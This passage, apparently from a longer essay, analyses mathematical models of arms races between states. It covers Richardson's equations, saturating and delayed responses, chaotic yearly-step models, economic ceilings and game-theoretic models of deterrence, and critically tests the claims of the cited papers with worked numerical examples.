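*Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* makes a bolder claim for the same kind of limit. It argues that propaganda without brakes inevitably leads to exponential growth and war, and that a limit expresses the hope that human hatred is finite, which gives the system a chance to stabilize. Neither claim follows from the equations. Hostility that rises with the rival's arms simply adds to the fear coefficient. If it raises that coefficient from 0.2 to 0.25 and the fatigue coefficient is 0.3, the race still settles, even though hostility has no upper limit. Finite hatred also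 does not stabilize the race if kl exceeds ab, and the paper itself calls ab > kl the "survival basis".

The stability tests in these papers support the same conclusion, since they depend on fear and fatigue and not on the limits on hostility. For coefficients that change over time, Martynyuk and colleagues show that the race without hostility is stable if ab is always at least (k + l)². When there is no delay, the test in the later paper requires ab to be only a quarter as large. For identical rivals, the first test requires fatigue to be at least twice as strong as fear, and the second requires it to be at least as strong.

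These models also assume that the fear coefficients are "bounded", meaning that k cannot go to infinity. Martynyuk and colleagues allow the coefficients to become arbitrarily large for nuclear powers while remaining bounded. The reaction ky still has no maximum, because even with a small, constant k it grows without limit if the arsenal y does.

### A fixed build rate and weapons that last

In the last row of the table, each side can build no more than 6 weapons a year, but the weapons never wear out and cost nothing to keep. Production reaches the limit after four and a half years, and each side's stock then grows by 6 weapons a year. After 25 years each side has more weapons than in the uncapped race with fatigue, although stocks in the uncapped race eventually become larger.

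The ceiling formula gives the same answer. As a gets smaller, the ceiling, (R + g)/a, rises, and when a is zero there is no ceiling. When a is very small, the build-up still levels off, but slowly. If weapons last a hundred years on average, a is 0.01, and a state that adds 6 a year will eventually stop at 600. After 20 years, though, it has 109 weapons, compared with 120 if none wore out, so nobody could tell from the count whether a plateau was coming. Reaching even half the ceiling takes about 69 years.

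Limited factory capacity is thus a weak reason to expect stocks of durable weapons to level off. Whether they do depends on how much the weapons cost to keep and how soon they become useless. Obsolescence counts as wear if a new technology makes old weapons worthless, but weapons that are still dangerous remain in the stock even if no general would order more of them.

A state could also stop because it has reached a target. Suppose it wants 100 weapons and builds at most 6 a year until it has them. Its stock then levels off at 100, even if weapons never wear out or need upkeep. The target stops the build-up, and the build rate only determines how long this takes.

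### A ceiling set by the economy

So far the modeller has chosen the value of C. Metz and Viorel (2020), in *Nonlinear economic growth dynamics in the context of a military arms race*, instead calculate the limit from an economic growth model. They wanted to examine the idea that the Soviet bloc damaged its economy by trying to match the armaments of a richer and more advanced rival.

Each country in the model has a certain amount of capital per worker, meaning machines, buildings and so on. Saving adds to it and depreciation and population growth reduce it, as in standard growth theory. Military spending is a further drain. Instead of weapons, the model has security, of which the two countries together always have exactly 1, so one side's gain is the other's loss. A country's military spending depends on its own capital and on its insecurity, which is the share of security that its rival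 has. For the more advanced country, with capital K₁ and a rival whose share of security is s₂, the equation is

dK₁/dt = 0.18K₁^(1/3) − 0.06K₁ − 0.1s₂K₁

The other country's equation is the same except that the first coefficient is 0.15, because its technology is less productive. The three terms on the right are saving, depreciation combined with population growth, and military spending.

Military spending cannot grow without limit in this model because both the country's budget and its reaction are limited. The budget is limited because extra capital becomes less and less productive. When K₁ is 1, saving is 0.18 and depreciation is 0.06. When K₁ is 8, saving has only doubled to 0.36, but depreciation has risen to 0.48, so capital shrinks even if the country spends nothing on arms. The reaction is limited because insecurity cannot exceed 1, so military spending is never more than a tenth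 of capital.

The following table shows where the two countries end up. Metz and Viorel give the capital figures for the arms race, and the other figures follow from their equations.

| | More advanced country | Less advanced country |
|---|---|---|
| Capital per worker without military spending | 5.20 | 3.95 |
| Capital per worker in the arms race | 2.77 | 1.26 |
| Share of security | 0.69 | 0.31 |
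| Yearly military spending per worker | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| Military spending as a share of saving | 34% | 53% |

Both countries end up spending the same amount on arms per worker. This is a much larger share of the poorer country's savings, so its capital falls by 68%, compared with 47% for its rival. The poorer country is also less secure. If the two countries had the same technology, the one that started with less capital would catch up, and each would have half the security.

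Metz and Viorel stress that the gap between the economies is wider than the gap in technology, but this comparison exaggerates the effect of the arms race. The technology ratio is 1.2, but the capital ratio would be 1.31 even if neither country spent anything on arms, because better technology also leads to more investment. The right baseline is therefore 1.31, and the arms race raises the ratio from there to 2.21, which is still a large effect.

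The size of the effect also depends on the coefficient of 0.1 for military spending. Metz and Viorel justify it by noting that military spending did not exceed 10% of GDP even at the height of the Cold War, but in their equations the coefficient multiplies capital, not GDP. The model therefore shows how an arms race could hold back a weaker economy, but it does not measure how much the Cold War did.

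The two countries take a long time to reach even a firm ceiling. The slowest part of the adjustment has a rate of 0.019 a year, so the remaining gap takes about 36 years to halve. A rivalry as long as the Cold War could end before the model's economies came close to their plateau.

Military spending levels off in the model, which has no measure of the number of weapons. It levels off only because technology does not improve. If both countries' technology improved by 1% a year, capital per worker and military spending would both grow by 1.5% a year in the long run.

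### When the ceiling rises

Growth of this kind changes the result for every model with a ceiling. Suppose the maximum reaction is R₀ today and grows at a rate r, and that fear is strong enough to keep the state's reaction at the maximum. The stock then approaches

x = R₀e^(rt)/(a + r) + g/a

The second part is constant and eventually hardly matters. The first part grows at the rate r, so the stock does too.

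The rivals who settle at 20 when R is fixed at 5 never level off if R instead grows by 3% a year. Each side has about 35 after 25 years, 71 after 50 and 308 after a century. The reaction has a strict limit at every moment, but the stock still doubles every 23 years. It stays about 9% below the level at which the current limit would stop it, because the limit keeps rising before the stock can catch up. An observer who compared the stock with that level each year would see a constant 91% and might report that the race had levelled off.

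The limit, R, matters only if it grows more slowly than the rivals' stocks would without it. Fear alone makes these stocks grow at about 10% a year. If R grew at 15%, it would soon be far above them, and the rivals would build as if there were no limit. In the long run, stocks therefore grow at the limit's rate or at the rate they would reach without it, whichever is lower.

A shrinking economy has the opposite effect. If R falls by 3% a year, the stock eventually falls towards the level that grievance alone sustains, even without a treaty or a change in either side's attitude.

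A budget limit can also rise while spending stays flat, because falling prices let the state afford more weapons. If prices fall fast enough, a flat budget can still fund an arms race. If the money available for arms grows by 2% a year while the cost of buying and keeping a weapon falls by 5%, the number of weapons the state can afford grows by about 7% a year. It therefore matters whether C is measured in dollars or in weapons.

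Arms-race theory can predict what the rivals will do with the resources they have, but it treats the growth of those resources as given, so it is little help in predicting how fast a ceiling will rise.

### Why a linear model cannot settle the question

Richardson's model can describe a saturating race quite well for a while. Any smooth reaction curve looks like a straight line over a short enough stretch. Near a rival's current stock y₀, it is approximately

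F(y) ≈ F(y₀) + F′(y₀)(y − y₀)

where F′(y₀) is the slope of the curve at that point. An analyst who fits Richardson's equation to data from this stretch will report the slope as the fear coefficient, and everything that does not vary with y as grievance.

The estimated slope and grievance both change as the race moves along the curve. For the rivals in the example of Caspary's model, the slope starts at 0.34, above the fatigue coefficient of 0.3, so an analyst at that point would predict a race without limit. Near the plateau the slope is only 0.14, and an analyst would call the race safely stable. Meanwhile, the apparent grievance has risen from 0.9 to 2.0. The countries' actual fear and grievance are the same at both points, and only their position on the curve has changed, but an analyst who took the two fits at face value would conclude that they had become less frightened and more resentful.

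The late fit is no more reliable than the early one when it is used far from the data. If the rival suddenly doubled its stock from 12.8 to 25.6, the linear equation would predict an extra 1.8 a year in military spending, but the saturating model gives only 1.2. A linear fit could also predict too small an increase. A state might react weakly to a rival's arsenal over the range observed so far, then much more strongly once the arsenal was large enough to destroy the state's forces in a first strike.

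Past arms levels can therefore support a linear model as a description of the years they cover. Whether the build-up will continue once arms reach ten times those levels depends on things the fit does not measure, such as the most the state could spend, what each weapon costs to maintain, and how soon it has to be replaced.

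## What do fear and slow reactions decide once growth is bounded?

When a state's reaction to its rival has a maximum, fear still determines whether a race starts and how fast it climbs, but not whether the build-up ends. In some models, fear also helps determine whether the rivals end up disarmed or heavily armed. Slow reactions can keep weapons stocks swinging around the level where they would otherwise settle.

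### Fear starts the race, and the maximum response limits it

Imagine two equal rivals with no grievance against each other. Each responds to the other's arms in a way that flattens as those arms grow:

dx/dt = Ry/(s + y) − ax

R is again the maximum response, and s is the half-saturation level, the rival's stock that provokes half of that response. Suppose R is 1, s is 4 and a is 0.1. A rival with 4 weapons then provokes 0.5 weapons a year, a rival with 36 provokes 0.9, and no rival can provoke more than 1.

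When y is very small, s + y is almost equal to s, so the response is about (R/s)y. The initial fear coefficient is therefore R/s, or 0.25. In the linear model, equal rivals with this coefficient would grow by 15% a year and double their stocks every 4.6 years for ever. In the saturating model, growth stops when R/(s + x) equals a, which gives

x* = R/a − s

or 6 weapons each. The table shows what happens when each side starts with half a weapon.

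| Model | Initial fear coefficient | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.25 | 2.2 | 10.0 | 904 | Grows without limit |
| R = 1, s = 4 | 0.25 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 5.3 | Settles at 6 |
| R = 1, s = 1 | 1.00 | 4.7 | 7.2 | 8.9 | Settles at 9 |
| R = 2, s = 4 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 10.3 | 15.4 | Settles at 16 |

Lowering s from 4 to 1, which makes the rivals four times as sensitive, greatly speeds up the race but raises its final level only from 6 to 9. Even extreme fear could not push that level past R/a, which is 10. Doubling the maximum response instead raises the final level from 6 to 16. After ten years these two races look almost the same, with 4.7 and 5.0 weapons a side, although the one with more sensitive rivals is more than halfway to its plateau and the other is less than a third of the way.

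Doubling R also doubles the initial fear coefficient, so the last row mixes two effects. Doubling s as well separates them. R/s stays at 0.25, so the race starts at its original pace, but it settles at 12 instead of 6. Halving a, for instance by making weapons last twice as long, changes the plateau as much as doubling R does, because the limit depends only on the ratio R/a.

Fear matters most when it barely exceeds fatigue. If s is 12, the initial fear coefficient is 0.08, below the fatigue coefficient a, and both arsenals shrink to nothing. If s is 9, the coefficient is 0.11 and the rivals settle at 1 weapon each. The plateau rises from zero towards R/a as fear increases past fatigue, whereas in the linear model with positive grievances it becomes enormous as fear approaches fatigue from below.

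An equilibrium between two equal rivals is stable if the slope of the response at that point, which takes the place of the fear coefficient k, is below a. For unequal rivals, the product of the two slopes must be below ab. In the first saturating race, the slope is 0.25 at zero and 0.04 at 6, so zero is unstable and 6 is stable. If the rivals cut their stocks from 6 to 0.1 each, they would be back at 3 within about 34 years and would keep building toward 6. In this model, restraint delays the buildup but does not change the level it approaches.

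### When small arsenals go unanswered

The conclusion changes if governments hardly react to a few weapons but react strongly once a rival could do serious damage. An S-shaped response describes this:

dx/dt = Ry²/(s² + y²) − ax

With the same values of R, s and a, a rival with 1 weapon provokes 0.06 a year, down from 0.2. A rival with 4 still provokes 0.5, and one with 8 provokes 0.8, slightly more than before.

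For equal rivals, one equilibrium is zero, and the others solve x² − 10x + 16 = 0, which gives 2 and 8. The slope of the response is 0 at zero, 0.16 at 2 and 0.04 at 8. Only the slope at 2 exceeds a, which is 0.1, so the rivals can settle at zero or at 8. The equilibrium at 2 is a threshold, and equal stocks below it fall to zero while those above it move toward 8. The satisfied but easily frightened rivals in the linear model also had a threshold, but above it their stocks grew without limit.

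Rivals can reverse an arms race with much smaller cuts early on. If they have 2.2 weapons each, giving up a tenth of their stocks is enough to turn the race into disarmament. Once they have 8 each, they would have to give up more than three-quarters, and if they cut only to 3 they would build back up to 8. But it is hard to tell in the early years whether rivals are disarming or building up. Rivals who start at 1.9 have 1.8 after a decade, and rivals who start at 2.1 have 2.2. It takes about 40 years for the first pair to fall to 1.1 and the second to reach 3.2.

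A small shock can have a permanent effect near the threshold. Suppose each side has 1.8 weapons and one adds 0.6 because of a false alarm. Close to the threshold, the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the two stocks total more than 4. The addition raises the total from 3.6 to 4.2, so both sides eventually climb to 8. The same addition would fade if each side had started with 0.5 or 8.

A temporary quarrel can also cause a lasting buildup. If two unarmed states each have a grievance of 0.1 a year, their stocks pass the threshold of 2 weapons each after about 28 years. They disarm if they settle the quarrel in year 25, but if they settle it in year 30, they keep arming until they have 8 weapons each. A permanent grievance above about 0.042 a year, less than a twentieth of the maximum response, removes the low equilibrium.

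Greater fear, meaning a smaller s, mostly lowers the threshold. If s falls from 4 to 1, the high equilibrium rises only from 8 to 9.9, but the threshold drops from 2 to 0.1, so almost any stock of weapons will start a race. If s rises instead, the threshold and the high equilibrium move closer until they meet at 5 weapons when s is 5. Beyond that, neither exists. With s at 4.9, the rivals would still hold 6 weapons each, but with s at 5.1 they would disarm completely, though slowly at first. A gradual easing of fear could therefore shrink the arsenals for years and then end the race.

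*Nonlinear Dynamic Models of Conflict via Multiplexed Interaction Networks* (2019) similarly describes national power as growing only above a critical mass and only up to a limit set by natural resources. This gives two stable levels with an unstable one between them. Outside factors such as trade can shift these levels, much as grievance does here. Smith notes that nonlinear arms-race models may have several equilibria, and increasing returns to military technology may also produce them.

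The case for early restraint depends on a low equilibrium, which exists only if the response to the first few weapons is weaker than fatigue. That response is hard to observe, because data from a race between large arsenals provide little information about how governments react to small ones. A government that reacts to every new weapon, however few there are, may not have a low equilibrium.

### A side that falls far behind

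So far each side has always built more when its rival had more. Richardson thought this incomplete. States keep arms in peacetime partly to overawe possible enemies, so a theory of arms races should allow for the possibility that the enemy gives in. The equations that Richardson published in 1939 therefore include a coefficient of "submissiveness", σ for one side and ρ for the other:

dx/dt = ky[1 − σ(y − x)] − ax + g

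dy/dt = lx[1 − ρ(x − y)] − by + h

Suppose k is 0.4 and σ is 0.05. Against a rival with 20 weapons, a state with 10 adds 4 a year out of fear, instead of the 8 it would add in the linear model. The response falls to zero if the state is 20 weapons behind, and if it is further behind, the rival's arms make it disarm. If the state is ahead, the bracket is greater than 1, so it reacts more strongly than in the linear model.

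In an even race, y − x is zero and the bracket equals 1. Submissiveness then has no effect, and two equal rivals with k above a race without limit, exactly as they would in the linear model. But the race has to stay even. For identical rivals, subtracting one equation from the other shows how a lead changes:

d(x − y)/dt = [kσ(x + y) − (a + k)](x − y)

When arsenals are small, the expression in square brackets is negative, so the lead shrinks and the rivals drift back to parity after a disturbance. When the combined stock exceeds (a + k)/kσ, even a tiny lead keeps growing. With a at 0.3, this threshold is 35 weapons, or 17.5 each.

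If g is 1, the weaker side in this example eventually disarms completely. The leader then has nothing to fear and lets its own arsenal shrink. Once the leader has about 22 weapons left, the weaker side starts rearming, and the cycle repeats roughly every 16 years. Submission has ended the runaway growth without a war, but the leader's stock still swings between about 14 and 45 weapons, and the weaker side's between 0 and 23.

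Multiplying out the bracket gives terms in y, y² and xy, so Rattinger sees no unusual obstacle to estimating the model from data with standard methods for linear equations.

### Reactions that arrive late

Stocks can also keep swinging because governments react to old information. An intelligence service needs time to count the rival's weapons, a parliament to debate the budget and a manufacturer to build the factories. Suppose all this takes τ years, so that the build-up today depends on the arsenals τ years ago:

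dx/dt = ky(t − τ) − ax(t − τ) + g

The other side's equation has the same form. Teresa Faria and Anatoliy Martynyuk analyse this model in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*. They prove that when ab exceeds kl, the equilibrium is stable only if τ is less than

π[(a + b) − √((a + b)² − 4(ab − kl))] / 4(ab − kl)

For equal rivals this simplifies to π/(2(a + k)). If a is 0.3 and k is 0.2, the critical delay is about 3.1 years. An earlier analysis by Hill had put the limit three times as high, at 9.4 years in this example. Two states that took five years to react would be within Hill's limit, but their stocks would not settle.

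Without a delay, two equal rivals close the gap between them at a rate of 50% per year, since a + k is 0.5. With a delay, they keep correcting a gap that has already closed, so the side that was behind overtakes the other, and then the same thing happens in reverse. If the delay is short, the swings shrink over time. At the critical delay they stay the same size, and a full cycle takes 12.6 years, four times the delay.

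For equal rivals, then, parity becomes unstable first, and at the critical delay they take turns being ahead. Their combined stock adjusts more slowly, at a rate of a − k, and would stay stable until the delay reached 15.7 years. Faria and Martynyuk instead describe a cycle of build-up, economic peak, fatigue and détente, then renewed fear, which suggests two countries arming and relaxing together.

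Faria and Martynyuk leave open whether more aggressive countries have less time to think. Their formula shows that they do in the linear model, where raising k from 0.2 to 0.28 shortens the critical delay from 3.1 to 2.7 years. Greater fatigue also shortens it, because a strong correction based on old information overshoots further.

Saturation can reverse the effect of fear on the critical delay. Near a plateau, that effect depends on the slope of the response there, which may be far below the initial fear coefficient. For the first saturating pair, with s at 4, the slope at the plateau is 0.04 and the critical delay is 11.2 years. For the pair that is four times as sensitive, the slope is 0.01 and the critical delay is 14.3 years. Because these more sensitive rivals are already reacting almost as strongly as they can, a change in the other side's arsenal has little effect on their response.

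If the first pair's delay is 12 years, any difference between the two stocks near the plateau of 6 grows instead of dying out, so the race does not settle at a steady level. The stocks still have a ceiling. Neither side can add more than R weapons a year, so a state with more than R/a + Rτ weapons, which is 22 here, must have had more than 10 weapons twelve years earlier. Fatigue based on that earlier stock outweighs even the maximum response, so the arsenal shrinks.

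Faria and Martynyuk distinguish two outcomes once the delay passes the critical value. In the "soft" case, the stocks settle into a stable cycle around the old equilibrium. In the "hard" case, no stable cycle exists nearby, and a disturbance sends the stocks away from the equilibrium. Which one occurs depends on how hostility changes when arsenals become large. The soft case is likely if people tire of hatred and hostility grows ever more slowly. The hard case is likely if each additional missile adds more hostility than the last.

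The paper interprets the hard case as escalation towards a catastrophic collision, but its proof only describes what happens close to the equilibrium, not where the stocks go after they leave it. The proof also requires that the response have no quadratic term at the equilibrium, so it does not directly cover the saturating curves above, which bend at their plateaus. The paper's broader conclusion, that peace is impossible beyond a certain reaction time, equates swings in arms levels with war.

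It also warns that the system risks getting out of control when the strength of the response multiplied by the delay exceeds 1/e, or about 0.37, but at that threshold the lead only begins to overshoot before settling. For the equal rivals above, the strength is a + k, so they reach the threshold at a delay of 0.74 years. The swings do not persist until the product reaches π/2, or about 1.57.

The biggest weakness is the assumption that a state reacts late to its own arsenal as well as to its rival's. Suppose instead that only information about the rival is late:

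dx/dt = ky(t − τ) − ax + g

If only the reactions to the rival are delayed, no delay can destabilize the equilibrium as long as ab exceeds kl, because each side's fatigue responds at once to its own stock and outweighs the late reactions. This version seems more realistic if a represents upkeep and wear, which take effect without a parliamentary debate. The version with both delays makes sense if a represents planners ordering weapons to reach a desired stock. A ministry that ignores weapons it has ordered but not yet received will keep ordering too many. Whether slow reactions destabilize a race may therefore depend on how well each government keeps track of its own orders.

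### Can an arms race be chaotic?

In a chaotic model, fixed rules determine every step, but a tiny difference in the starting point grows until long-range forecasts are useless. *Chaos As A Tool For Exploring Questions of International Security* uses this loss of predictability to represent crisis instability and the possible outbreak of war.

Two equations like Richardson's cannot produce chaos if time is continuous, the coefficients are constant and there is no delay, even if the responses are curved. One way to get chaos is to let the two states decide once a year. Alvin Saperstein proposed such a model in the journal *Nature* in 1984. If u and v are the shares of their resources that the two states devote to arms, the model can be written as

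u(next year) = 4pv(1 − v)

v(next year) = 4qu(1 − u)

where p and q are constants between 0 and 1. Each state spends more as its rival's share rises towards one half, and less as it rises further. If the rivals are identical, both equations reduce to the logistic map, a standard example of chaos. Faber and Koppelaar (1995), in *Chaos Theory and Social Science*, give its four regimes:

| Value of p | What happens to each state's share |
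|---|---|
| Below 0.75 | Approaches a stable value |
| 0.75 to 0.862 | Alternates between two values |
| 0.862 to 0.892 | Cycles through more and more values |
| Above 0.892 | Varies chaotically |

Suppose p is 0.95 and both states start by spending 30.0% of their resources on arms in one run and 30.1% in another. After ten years the shares in the two runs are still almost equal, at 93.4% and 93.0%, but after 18 years they are 85% and 23%.

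The chaos comes from the downturn in the response. The saturating curves earlier in this section flatten but never turn down. If equal rivals with equal stocks followed one of those curves in yearly steps, they would approach a plateau steadily. Richardson's submissiveness is a possible motive for the downturn, but Saperstein's version depends only on the rival's share, not on the gap between the two sides, so each state backs down even when it is level with its rival.

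The numbers are also hard to believe. Each of the two identical states spends at most a share p of its resources in response to the other, and it reaches that maximum when its rival spends half of its own. Chaos therefore requires states that would spend more than 89% of their resources on arms. In the first run above, the share jumps from 34% to 85% in a single year.

*Chaos in the international arms race* (Grossmann and Mayer-Kress, 1989) built on Saperstein's model and refined the definitions of its variables. According to Faber and Koppelaar, the paper's simulations become chaotic more abruptly, and at lower parameter values, than the logistic map. This weakens the objection about implausibly high spending but makes the prediction of chaos depend more on the exact form of the equations.

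In a later model, Masaki Tomochi and Mitsuo Kono of Chuo University in Tokyo made each state's reaction a nonlinear function of the gap in weapons and military spending. A physics bulletin reposted by Choate (1998) reports that the race in their model can become chaotic when the two countries' economic situations differ, and is more predictable when they are similar. Physics World's *Chaos and the arms race* (1998) explains that enmity can promote armament in the model and deterrence can suppress it, while a large gap may provoke irrational actions. Slow responses also make the race more chaotic.

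Feichtinger, Behrens and Prskawetz (1997), in *Complex dynamics and control of arms race*, also found that chaos can arise when the two sides follow different nonlinear strategies in a Richardson-type model with yearly steps. But it occurs only if neither side has the advantage in both its level of armament and its ability to keep paying for arms. In their model, economic inequality alone therefore does not rule out chaos, which might still arise when a rich state faces a poorer but better-armed one.

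Physics World presents Tomochi and Kono's model as a better way to predict real behaviour, and gives the example of small, isolated countries such as Serbia taking greater risks. A chaotic model may help explain why long-range forecasts fail, but it cannot make them reliable. Even its short-range forecasts require accurate parameter values.

Those values are based on very little data. Saperstein estimated the parameters for the rivalries of France, Britain and the Soviet Union with Germany and Italy before the Second World War. Each of the 12 equations relied on only two observations, from 1934–35 or 1936–37, so Faber and Koppelaar concluded that the results had almost no reliability. Ten of the equations fell in the stable regime. Of the other two, the Soviet response to Germany was chaotic, and the Soviet response to Italy alternated between two values. Taken at face value, the ten stable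 equations suggest that spending was predictable shortly before the war, which gives little support to the idea that wars break out when arms races become unpredictable.

More observations would help, but measurement errors can make a simple process with random shocks look much like a chaotic one. Faber and Koppelaar describe a possible test in which researchers fit a nonlinear model, restart it from slightly different values and check whether its forecasts diverge from the data. If they do not, a linear model might fit just as well. The test needs a long series, and many arms races are short. Rattinger points out that with six observations and four explanatory variables, a model must account for more than 99% of the variation for its fit to be statistically significant.

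## Why might a state stop building before it runs out of resources?

A state may stop building because more weapons would no longer make it safer, or because the extra safety is worth less than what the money could buy elsewhere. The states in Richardson's equations don't weigh these reasons, but in the models below, governments choose how much to arm. The level at which they stop depends on what they want the weapons for, and with some aims they never stop.

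### How many missiles are enough?

In 1964, Intriligator suggested modelling an arms race by the stock of weapons that suits each side best, given what its rival has. In his 1975 article *Strategic Considerations in the Richardson Model of Arms Races*, he traced these choices to the aims of a nuclear war. To deter an attack, a state needs enough missiles to absorb a first strike and still do unacceptable damage. To be able to strike first, it needs enough to destroy most of its rival's missiles, so that it can tolerate the retaliation.

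Waddell (1961), in *A Strategic Force Deterrence Model*, gives the simplest algebra for the first aim. If a state needs N missiles to survive, and each of the rival's y missiles can destroy q of its own, it needs

x = N + qy

Suppose a state wants N = 100 missiles left after an attack, and each attacking missile destroys q = 0.5 missiles on average. Against a rival with 200 missiles, the state needs 200, because it would lose 100 and have 100 left. Two equal rivals both have enough when each has N/(1 − q) missiles, which is also 200.

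This is Richardson's equation in its desired-stock form, with q in place of k/a and N in place of g/a. The fear coefficient now reflects how vulnerable the missiles are. The grievance term reflects how much retaliation it takes to deter the rival, so g would be positive even for a government with no resentment.

The second aim requires many more missiles. If a government would accept retaliation by 20 missiles, it needs two missiles for each one the rival has beyond 20. When both sides have this aim and more than 40 missiles each, each wants more than the other has, and the race has no limit. It also has no limit if only one side has this aim and the other wants to deter. The deterring side wants at least 100 of its missiles to survive a first strike, and its rival wants no more than 20 of them to survive, so no pair of stocks can satisfy both. Stocks can therefore level off at a sufficient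 size only if both governments give up the ability to disarm each other.

American planners disagreed about what their nuclear weapons should be able to destroy. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*, assured destruction required only enough surviving warheads to destroy an opponent's cities and civilian industry, while the Air Force wanted a larger force that could also hit protected military targets. The analyst Ivan Oelrich, quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Arms Race Was Fed by More Than Just the Need*, said that neither side needed more weapons than the other had cities as long as cities were the only targets, but that once weapons became targets, each side's needs depended on the other's arsenal.

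In Waddell's formula, damage rises in proportion to the number of attacking missiles. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) allows for several missiles aimed at the same target. Each has a 50% chance of destroying it, and the defender again needs 100 survivors.

| Defender's missiles | Share the attacker must destroy | Missiles the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | One half | 200 |
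| 400 | Three quarters | 800 |
| 800 | Seven eighths | 2,400 |

The table, read from right to left, shows how many missiles a state needs against a given rival. If the rival's stock grows twelvefold, from 200 to 2,400, the state has to quadruple its own. The state's response grows more slowly as the rival arms, but it has no maximum, so this is a weaker form of saturation than the terms in earlier sections.

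The difference between Waddell's formula and Schelling's arithmetic matters most when missiles carry several warheads. Suppose each missile carries three, and each warhead has a 50% chance of destroying a missile in its silo. In Waddell's formula q is then 1.5, and equal rivals never have enough missiles. By Schelling's arithmetic they can stop at 800 each, four times as many as with single warheads. An attacker could then aim three warheads at every silo, and one missile in eight, or 100, would survive. Waddell's formula overstates the losses because it counts a second hit on the same silo as the loss of another missile.

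### Weighing weapons against other spending

In the models so far, governments want a fixed number of survivors, whatever the cost. In *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race*, Brito and Intriligator (1974) instead assume that each government weighs security against consumption, now and in the future. Suppose a missile costs $10 million, upkeep is 5% of the price a year, and the government discounts the future at 5% a year. Having one more missile then costs the public about $1 million of consumption a year. The government stops building when the security gained from another missile is worth no more than that.

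Brito and Intriligator measure security by working out how a missile war would go. Missiles take time to arrive, so the other side can launch its own before they land. Neither side knows which silos are empty, so warheads fired late in the war are more likely to be wasted. In the case they analyse, a country that attacks both missiles and cities starts with the missiles, then switches to cities and doesn't switch back.

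One arms-race model provably has a pair of arms levels at which neither government wants to change its stock. The proof assumes that governments value both consumption and security, with diminishing benefits from each. It also assumes that the value of extra consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, so no government ever spends its whole income on arms. Finally, the proof requires that each extra missile add less and less security at high arms levels, which follows from how the model represents war.

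The budget still limits each government's stock of missiles in this argument. The assumption about consumption keeps the stock below national income divided by the upkeep cost of one missile, and the proof uses this limit to show that an equilibrium exists. But governments stop building before they reach the limit, at the point where they would rather spend the money on something else. The proof does not show that there is only one equilibrium.

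Brito and Intriligator also conclude that the equilibrium is stable if both governments are "myopic", meaning that each builds as if the rival's current stock will stay the same. If governments use current trends to predict the rival's future stock and build for it, the equilibrium may not be stable.

### When a surprise build-up no longer pays

Fearon models governments that think ahead. In the basic model, weapons never wear out and cost nothing to maintain. The factory-limited race in an earlier section grew for ever under these conditions, but in Fearon's model two equal states stop building, because each can see when a sudden build-up by the other would no longer be dangerous.

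In each round, both states decide at the same time whether to build one unit of arms. Each then sees what the other has done and decides whether to attack. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least m times as many arms as the defender, and the winner takes over the loser.

Suppose a state needs at least 1.5 times its rival's arms to conquer it (m = 1.5), and neither state has any arms. A state that built alone would face an unarmed rival and conquer it, so both build. At one unit each, building alone would give a state a two-to-one advantage, so both build again. At two each, the advantage would be three to two, which is just enough, so they build once more. At three each, the advantage would be only four to three, or 1.33, which is too little to win, so both stop even though they have the resources to build more.

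In general, equal states stop at the first whole number above 1/(m − 1).

| Advantage an attacker needs (m) | Units at which both stop |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 11 |
| 1 | They never stop |

A unit is the amount a state can build before its rival notices and responds. If each side can build 100 missiles a year and takes a year to respond, a unit is 100 missiles, and each side stops at 300 when m is 1.5. If better inspection halves the response time, a unit is 50 missiles and each side stops at 150. Better monitoring can therefore lower the plateau even if neither government's aims change.

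Fearon infers that a promise to stay below the stopping level would not hold. Such promises are usually backed by a threat to resume arming, but a state that has lost a war cannot carry out that threat. Talks could help later, if weapons are costly to keep and some change makes a lower level safe. Either side might invite an attack by cutting first, but they could cut together. Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), a published successor to this model, similarly finds that the risk of attack limits how far states can agree to restrict arms.

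States may fight rather than finish the build-up if arming costs more than war. Fearon gives an example from a version of the model where victory is uncertain. Each unit costs half a round's income, and conquest raises the winner's income by 80%. If the odds of winning equal the ratio of forces, the states stop at three units each. If the odds equal the square of that ratio, so that a small lead matters more, they would need six each. Starting from nothing, they would rather fight at even odds than pay for six units. If they already had four or five each, they would build the rest and stay at peace.

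Upkeep can have the same effect. In the example that stops at three units, Fearon's condition for peace implies that upkeep of 2% of a unit's price per round raises the minimum to four. Above about 3%, no level is stable, because a state would rather gamble on a war than maintain its deterrent indefinitely. Fearon's model probably exaggerates the temptation to fight, since it has only two states and the winner never needs weapons again. In Caspary's model, by contrast, upkeep stops the build-up.

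Rivals with different aims are harder to predict. Suppose one state wants territory and the other only wants to be safe. If the second were certain to build, the first would save its money, but then the second would have no reason to build. Each therefore builds only with some probability, and war can follow if the expansionist state builds while the other does not. In Fearon's examples the risk of war is only about 0.2% to 1.5%, and the race usually ends after only the security-seeking state has armed. In one example, though, the chance of war rises to 46% if both states build in the first round.

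A difference in building speed can be more dangerous. If the gain from conquest is again 80% and the odds of winning equal the ratio of forces, a state that builds more than 1.25 times as fast as its rival attacks in the first round. Waiting would not improve its chances, because the ratio stays constant as both build.

States that want no territory may also race because they are unsure of each other's aims. In a simple case where each side has one unit and building costs are the same as before, a peaceful state builds a second if it thinks there is more than about an 8% chance that its rival is expansionist. Fear in this case depends on what the state believes about its rival's aims, unlike Richardson's coefficient, which is a fixed reaction to the rival's arms.

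Fearon's results suggest that a greater defensive advantage is always better, because states stop building sooner and are less tempted to fight. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) agree that a strong defensive advantage is best, since small arsenals are then enough to deter attack. But they argue that as the advantage shifts towards offence, states' welfare first falls and then rises again. A small shift towards defence therefore does not always leave states better off, even though the lowest plateau in arms may be the best outcome.

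### Can a build-up end in mutual deterrence?

Intriligator and Brito (1984), in *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, argue that an arms race can lead to peace and that disarmament can lead to war, depending on how many weapons each side has at the start and at the end. As Zagare and Kilgour (2000) explain in *Perfect Deterrence*, the model assumes that a state attacks if it can reduce the other's retaliation to an acceptable level. A state deters its rival if it could absorb a first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage.

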